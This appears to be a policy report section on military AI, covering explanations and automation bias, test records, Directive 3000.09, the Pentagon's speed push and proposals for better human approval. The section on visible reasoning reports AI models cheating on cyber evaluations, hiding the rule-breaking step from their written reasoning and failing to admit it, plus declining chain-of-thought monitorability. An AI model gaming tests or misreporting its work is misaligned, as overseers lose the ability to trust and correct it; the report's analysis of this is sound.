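*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that when developers explain a complex system with a simpler model, the explanation inherently differs from how the system operates. The explanation can still be useful, just as a road map is useful because it leaves things out. But if the simpler model matches the system in 95% of cases, the other 5% may well include the unusual ones for which a commander most needs an explanation.

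### When explanations make people accept wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received written explanations with an AI's advice. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, the share who overrode it was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

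Explanations still improve results if the AI is usually right. With these percentages, an AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases would lead to about 67 correct decisions without explanations and 71 with them. If it is right in only 25 of 100, as the Air Force's target recogniser was after a change of sensor, explanations would slightly reduce the number of correct decisions, from about 47.5 to 46.9. The benefit therefore depends on the AI's reliability, which the commander wanted to judge from the explanation.

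Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, including 11 studies from healthcare and several from defence. They conclude that explanations may make users more willing to accept a system but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study, 92 radiologists looked for breast cancer with an AI's help. Heat maps improved their accuracy when the AI was right but tended to make them overdiagnose when it was wrong, probably because they focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between the groups were not significant, so this result is only suggestive. In another study, of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong.

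Wrong advice can mislead even experts, and an explanation would have to counteract that effect. In another study in the review, 27 radiologists scored mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

The review may make explanations look worse than they are. Romeo and Conti looked for studies of over-reliance and left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. They also summarised the studies one by one instead of calculating an average effect, so the review doesn't show how much harm explanations do. But other research also links explanations to over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate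 or even consistent.

Giving people an alternative does not necessarily help either. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which the AI's explanations compared its recommendation with another option. People relied on wrong recommendations about as often as they did with ordinary explanations. The researchers think this was because the other option was always even worse than the AI's mistake. A general could similarly accept a bad plan if a staff officer presented it alongside a terrible one.

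### When explanations help people catch an error

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the explanation made a mistake very obvious, the average rate of over-reliance was 0%. People relied more on wrong answers when the explanations were written. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easier than agreeing.

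This approach suits a maze because anyone can see when a route runs into a wall. Some intelligence questions are similar. If a chatbot identifies a ship's cargo as nuclear components and displays the relevant line of the manifest, an analyst can read it in seconds. A forecast that an enemy will attack within a day can't be checked this way, and a list of the factors behind it would give the analyst more claims to assess.

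People also make better use of an AI if they have to think before accepting its answer. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who received explanations or a statement of the AI's uncertainty, and did equally well when the AI was right. But they liked these methods less and trusted the system less. An army that chose the design its soldiers preferred could easily pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

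Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has drawbacks too. In a study of cardiologists and radiologists, some stuck to their initial judgement when the AI disagreed, and when it agreed, they could become too trusting of it later. Deciding first also takes time, which air-defence crews rarely have.

### Reading the inside of a model

A more direct approach is to study what the parts of a network do. One of DARPA's teams linked individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, to things such as wheels and handlebars, so that software could generate the explanation that an object was a bicycle because it had both. To identify a neuron's function, researchers can look at which inputs activate it most strongly, then change its activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

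This is harder than it sounds, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers at Anthropic have therefore also looked for combinations of neurons that represent a single concept.

Such research could help developers a great deal before a system goes into service. If they found that a neuron for muddy ground strongly affected the score for "tank", they could collect pictures of tanks on roads and test the model again. The research would be less useful to a commander, who can't study thousands of neurons during an operation and would need to know how they work together. At Minab, such research would not have revealed that the building had become a school, because the error was in the database.

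### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the explanation a commander would want. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by a large group of AI researchers, described monitoring this text as a promising way to detect a model's intention to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last.

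When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught models cheating in its cyber tests in July 2026, some had written almost no reasoning for the step that broke the rules, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. An officer who relied on a model's own account of its work would have missed many of these cases.

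*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 paper for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Inc. Russia reported that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found newer models increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI's researchers don't regard this as proof of deception, and recommend also checking a model's actions, results and internal activity.

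The decline is partly due to the cost of computing power. OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model that writes long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. A military buyer could decide that easier monitoring is worth paying for. But even complete reasoning can be bad, as Mythos 5's was when it attacked a real programmer's project.

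### Reasons or a good test record

People who want explanations for lethal decisions point out that a strike kills particular people, and a test record only describes a group. Even if Lavender was right about 90% of the names on its list, an officer could not use that figure to work out which names were wrong. Seeing the features behind a score could sometimes help. An analyst who saw that SKYNET had flagged a phone because of its owner's travel and contacts could ask whether the owner's job explained both. But the reasons help only if the analyst is willing to ask. The NSA's analysts knew that Ahmad Zaidan worked for Al Jazeera and still labelled him a member of al-Qaeda.

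The opposing view is that commanders already depend on judgement they can't inspect. An experienced analyst may recognise a missile launcher without being able to explain how, and people often give wrong accounts of their own decisions. If a well-tested machine kills fewer civilians than an officer who gives good reasons, insisting on reasons will lead to more civilian deaths. Explanations may also be impractical. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, wrote for the Modern War Institute that commanders have less and less time to grasp a system's logic, and that users rarely have the expertise to audit a system's output.

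The comparison with people is fair, but it leaves out that headquarters using the same model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 headquarters each have an analyst with an independent 1% chance of mistaking a new type of decoy for a missile launcher. On average, one headquarters will get it wrong. If all 100 instead use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the decoy fools it, the average is still one, but either all of them get it wrong or none do. An analyst can also answer follow-up questions, and colleagues usually have some idea of what confuses people.

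Test records are least reliable as a guide when conditions change. Suppose developers test a recogniser on 9,900 pictures taken in clear weather and 100 taken in snow. It identifies 98% of the first group correctly and 50% of the second, so its overall accuracy is 97.5%. In a war fought in snow, its accuracy would be about 50%, though with only 100 test pictures the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The test provides no accuracy figure for conditions it didn't include.

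Rare events cause a similar problem. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate *e* could still be as high as the value that solves this equation, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 perfect tests, the error rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 cases without an error. They could collect that many pictures of trucks, but not that many examples of nuclear attacks. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions of what people will do, for which there are no accurate models and little direct data.

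These gaps don't show that explanations would do better. Druce and colleagues trained a program to play the arcade game Amidar about as well as a person. They tried to explain its moves by asking what it would have done if, for example, an enemy were absent, but the answers made no sense. They then removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, and the program's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations. People who favour explanations and people who favour testing could both cite this example, since the attempt to explain the program raised the suspicion and a new test confirmed it.

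For software that recognises objects, test results from the conditions in which it will be used are a better basis for trust than an explanation of each output. Where such results don't exist, an explanation can suggest what to test next, but it can't replace the tests. Commanders have the strongest case for demanding reasons when those reasons concern the target. An officer should be able to see the evidence that a building is a base or that a man is a fighter, and can check much of it without knowing how a model produced its score.

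### Cheaper aids

A calibrated confidence score shows how often answers like this one have been right. It is easy to produce once developers have test data, and it would have helped users of the Air Force recogniser if it had stayed accurate after the change of sensor. But developers can calibrate a score only for conditions they have tested, so, like the test record, it is unreliable in other conditions. It also helps only if users act on it, and in the ingredient study a statement of uncertainty worked less well than making people think first.

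Commanders can use source dates without knowing how the model works. At Minab, the date when someone last confirmed the building's use would have shown the weakness in the record, which a heat map could not. Commanders reportedly dismissed alerts about old intelligence, so dates alone might not have saved the school. The dates would be more useful if staff sorted the list by them and checked the oldest records first, particularly for buildings in towns.

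A system that withholds an answer when its confidence is low goes further, because the user has no answer to accept. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 errors in 1,000 pictures, and 70 of them are among the 200 pictures on which it is least confident. If it withholds answers on those 200, its accuracy is about 96% on the rest, compared with 90% on the full set, and analysts examine the other 200 themselves. This method works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and the Air Force recogniser was not. A simple rule could have dealt with that failure by rejecting any picture from a type of sensor or a viewing angle that the developers had not tested.

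Officers who need more targets might turn such a rule off, just as Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold. Others might assume that every answer the system gives is safe, a mistake some Central Command staff reportedly made when Maven showed no warning. But a refusal is much harder to overlook than a small number in the corner of a screen, and a commander can understand it without technical training.

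## Rules on training, testing and human approval

Commanders can rely on test results only if someone has run the right tests. They are more likely to recognise a bad answer if they have learned where the system tends to fail. Some official rules require this testing and training, but the most detailed ones apply to weapons, so they do little to prevent errors like the false report about the Chinese ship.

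### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A person chooses the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, although software may find, track and rank them. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

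The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The 2012 version did not require such approval either, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out.

Most of the requirements concern preparation. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and test them again after changes. They must train operators and make sure commanders understand a system's limits. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself.

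Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces use them. A modified version needs new approval if it will work in a substantially different environment, a sensible precaution against distribution shift. But the deputy defence secretary can waive approval when the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against large attacks, or attacks that come with little warning, don't need this approval. Patriot and Aegis would probably be exempt, though they would still have to meet the rules on testing, training and controls.

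The directive came after the Patriot shootdowns, but its rule on controls addresses almost exactly the failure that led to the loss of the F/A-18. Controls that met this standard would have shown the tactical director that readying the launchers would fire a missile.

The testing rule might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because tests had already revealed the underlying fault and nobody corrected it. The directive calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", so a senior official still has to decide that a known fault is unacceptable.

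In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

### Decision support, intelligence and cyber tools

The directive excludes cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon, so it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into the wrong network or a chatbot that writes an intelligence report. It is less clear whether the directive covers Maven, because software that finds and ranks targets falls under it only as part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition and overlook the software that directs it.

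CSIS proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human action. The wider definition could soon matter because the military approved an unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which can also be true because the doctrine describes a possible future.

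The proposed definition would probably not have covered Maven at Minab, where a person approved the strike. But CSIS also suggests covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and might have included Maven.

The Pentagon has guidance for AI that isn't part of a weapon. A 2021 memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including testing and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from four projects said their requirements did not align with the principles, and three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and they cannot represent all of the department's projects. But without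 monitoring, a unit could easily miss a fall in accuracy when conditions change.

A 2024 framework from the Biden administration came close to addressing the false ship report. It prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. Trump's June memorandum revoked the order behind this framework, along with its associated guidance. The ship incident happened in the spring, so the rule was probably still in force but did not prevent the error. The analyst could have argued that the report was not based "solely" on AI, because the chatbot had used real intercepts.

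Trump's memorandum applies to both intelligence agencies and the armed forces. It gave officials 120 days to introduce training on AI's capabilities and limitations and to submit standard testing methods for review. It also distinguishes reliability (performance under given conditions) from robustness (which includes performance outside the intended conditions). The Air Force target recogniser that failed after a change of sensor lacked robustness. Standard tests could reveal such a weakness before a war, but the public text sets no minimum score.

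### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support and intelligence tools as well as weapons. The more than 50 countries that have endorsed it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits well enough to make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

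This provision applies directly to the Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence. It would have helped less in the ship case, where the commanders apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved. The declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't specify how a government should check that someone understands a system.

Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a UN group's working draft on lethal autonomous weapons also refers to automation bias. The group has been negotiating possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft definition covers weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Patriot's automatic mode could meet this definition, but Lavender and Maven would not if a person approved each target.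 The draft therefore addresses automation bias but doesn't cover many of the tools that make it likely.

The United States and China have made narrower statements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account had a more general line about keeping AI "always under human control".

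The 2024 statement rules out a machine launching on its own, but it would not have prevented a launch based on any of the false alarms between 1979 and 1983. If an American or Soviet leader had believed one and ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January. Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A Barrier Removal Board now meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy also promotes GenAI.mil, meant for all three million of the department's personnel.

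Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has classed barriers in areas including testing as "operational risks". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objects that this turns oversight from a basic requirement into a negotiable exception.

A good argument for getting software to users early is that they find faults testers miss. CSIS describes how Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew as soldiers asked for more. But this method works best for failures that users can see and report, such as an error on a map, which a soldier will soon notice. It works less well for target lists, because soldiers may never learn that a list contained the wrong man.

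The board cannot waive tests that the law requires, but the office that oversees these tests has shrunk. Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The GAO found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Some of the office's staff feared that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests. Directive 3000.09 relies on the same office to set standards for realistic testing. The directive is department policy rather than law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it.

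The Pentagon applies its case for speed in a September 2026 memo on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. This is reasonable when a drone may be minutes away. However, the memo also requires a signed explanation for any rejected request. If approvals don't need an equally careful explanation, a busy official has a reason to approve doubtful requests.

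### Anthropic's objection

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. Anthropic objected partly on grounds of reliability, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that today's most advanced models are not dependable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary.

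The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. It can reasonably argue that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide when a weapon is ready, since Directive 3000.09 already requires testing. But a sound decision requires knowledge of how the model fails, which the supplier may understand better, as well as where it will be used, which the military understands better.

Anthropic's restriction would not have prevented the Minab strike. It applied to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, while Claude was part of a system that supported human decisions.

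Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule protects units from losing a tool during an operation, or from an update that makes it behave differently from the version they tested. But it could delay a repair if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault.

### Whether human approval is enough

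Kahn argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not mean that person can catch its errors. Sometimes intervening makes things worse. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots are told to keep their hands off the control stick because the computer sets the angle more safely.

Carrier launches show that a rule requiring human control of every action could cause accidents, and that the value of human control depends on the task. They don't show that commanders should defer to a targeting system, because a launch is a task that engineers understand well and the Navy has repeated many times, unlike deciding whether a man belongs to Hamas.

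Requiring human approval can also give people a way to avoid responsibility. Michael Hay, a research psychologist who works for the US Army, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look reckless, while commanders who did what the AI suggested can defend themselves by pointing to how advanced it was. Hay describes incentives and does not show how often this happens. But his argument suggests that formal accountability may not be enough if investigators accept the AI's recommendation as an excuse.

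People approved the Minab strike and the preparations to board the Chinese ship, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented either error. But people also recognised the NORAD alarms as false and called off the boarding, because they had time to check evidence unaffected by the machines' mistakes. A 20-second voice check on a Lavender target was much weaker protection.

Adding checks carries risks, because slow or absent AI can also get people killed. The Washington Institute reported that AI sped up threat warnings to aircrews over Iran, and requiring an analyst to approve each warning could bring back some of the delay. Hesitating to use a defensive system can be disastrous too. In 1987, the crew of the USS Stark did not stop two Iraqi missiles, and 37 sailors died.

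A simple calculation shows why these cases need different rules. Let *e* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *c* the chance that a check catches the error, *H* the expected deaths from acting on it, and *D* the expected deaths from waiting. The check saves lives on average if:

*e* × *c* × *H* > *D*

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a building on a target list is no longer military, a check would catch 80% of such errors, and a wrong strike would kill 100 people. The check then prevents 0.8 deaths per building on average. Waiting an hour to hit a building that has stood there for years would usually do far less harm than skipping the check.

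Suppose a missile warning to an aircrew has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the check again catches 80% of errors. If an unnecessary manoeuvre causes 0.01 deaths on average, the check prevents only 0.0016 deaths per warning. If waiting for the check creates a 1% chance of losing a two-person crew, the delay causes 0.02 deaths on average, more than 12 times as many as the check prevents. These figures are invented, but commanders could estimate the real ones before a war and decide which warnings should go straight to the cockpit.

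### What the main proposals would have caught

Researchers, officials and members of Congress have proposed several ways to make human approval more effective. Most would have helped in at least one of the known cases, but none in all of them.

| Proposal | Error it could have caught | Error it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Users must demonstrate that they know a system's limits | Minab: staff expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence | Chinese ship: commanders apparently did not know that AI was involved |
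| Someone checks the main claim against independent evidence | Minab: recent pictures or a web search could have revealed the school | Flight 655: the captain of the Sides reached the right conclusion but did not pass it on |
| Reviewers get a minimum amount of time | Lavender: one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | Tornado: the crew had about one minute to decide |
| Developers test the system in field conditions | Air Force recogniser: accuracy was poor with a different sensor and angle | Minab: the database entry was wrong in any conditions |
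| Labels show what AI contributed to a report | Chinese ship: a chatbot had identified the cargo | Lavender: the officers already knew that a machine had produced the names |
| Investigators assess the results of strikes | Lavender: they could have found out whether accuracy fell when officers lowered the threshold | Minab: the strike took place on the first day of the war |

A qualification should test what people know about an AI system and what they do when it fails. Hay wants the Army to study this at its combat training centres, where soldiers work under stress and with little sleep. Units already practise with maps and compasses in case GPS fails, and he thinks they should also practise with AI output that is wrong or missing. Researchers could also compare confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured markers to see which leads soldiers to make the fewest mistakes. Evidence that training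 reduces automation bias is still too limited for the Army to rely on a certificate.

The automated checks that Central Command added to Maven after Minab are independent only if they use evidence other than the old database entry. Someone must also have the authority to stop an operation when a check finds a problem, so that commanders can't set the warning aside, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

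There is often more time for review than one would expect from the pace of a war. Reviewing 1,000 planned targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of work, which 50 analysts could do in ten hours. The Minab planners reportedly had days, though they may not have had 50 suitable analysts. A minimum review time is also useless if reviewers spend it rereading the same record. A missile crew can't wait half an hour, so it has to rely on earlier testing, training and well-designed controls.

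Field tests should include the sensors, weather and enemy tactics that a unit expects to face. They should also include the people who will use the system, because even an accurate system can still lead to bad decisions if its display is confusing. Because nobody can test every situation in advance, the services also need to keep checking accuracy after a system goes into use.

The Pentagon's own software rules offer a possible model for labeling AI-generated intelligence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 the Pentagon has treated AI-generated code as unverified and required human approval of AI-generated changes that affect safety or security. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. A similar rule for intelligence could have marked the chatbot's claim about the ship's cargo as unverified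 until a person compared it with the manifest. Intelligence readers arguably need the warning more than developers do, because developers can run a program to see whether it works, while there may be no comparable test for an intelligence report.

A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill, then still a draft, would also ban using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A separate bill proposed banning AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee's bill would not. The committee made the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions. That office has lost staff, and its proposed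 budget was two-thirds smaller.

The bill would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use it to find errors that several units had treated as isolated incidents. Assessments after strikes would add errors that nobody noticed at the time, but only if investigators also examined strikes that seemed successful. Other units could learn from these records only if the Pentagon shared them, and it has so far withheld its findings on Minab.
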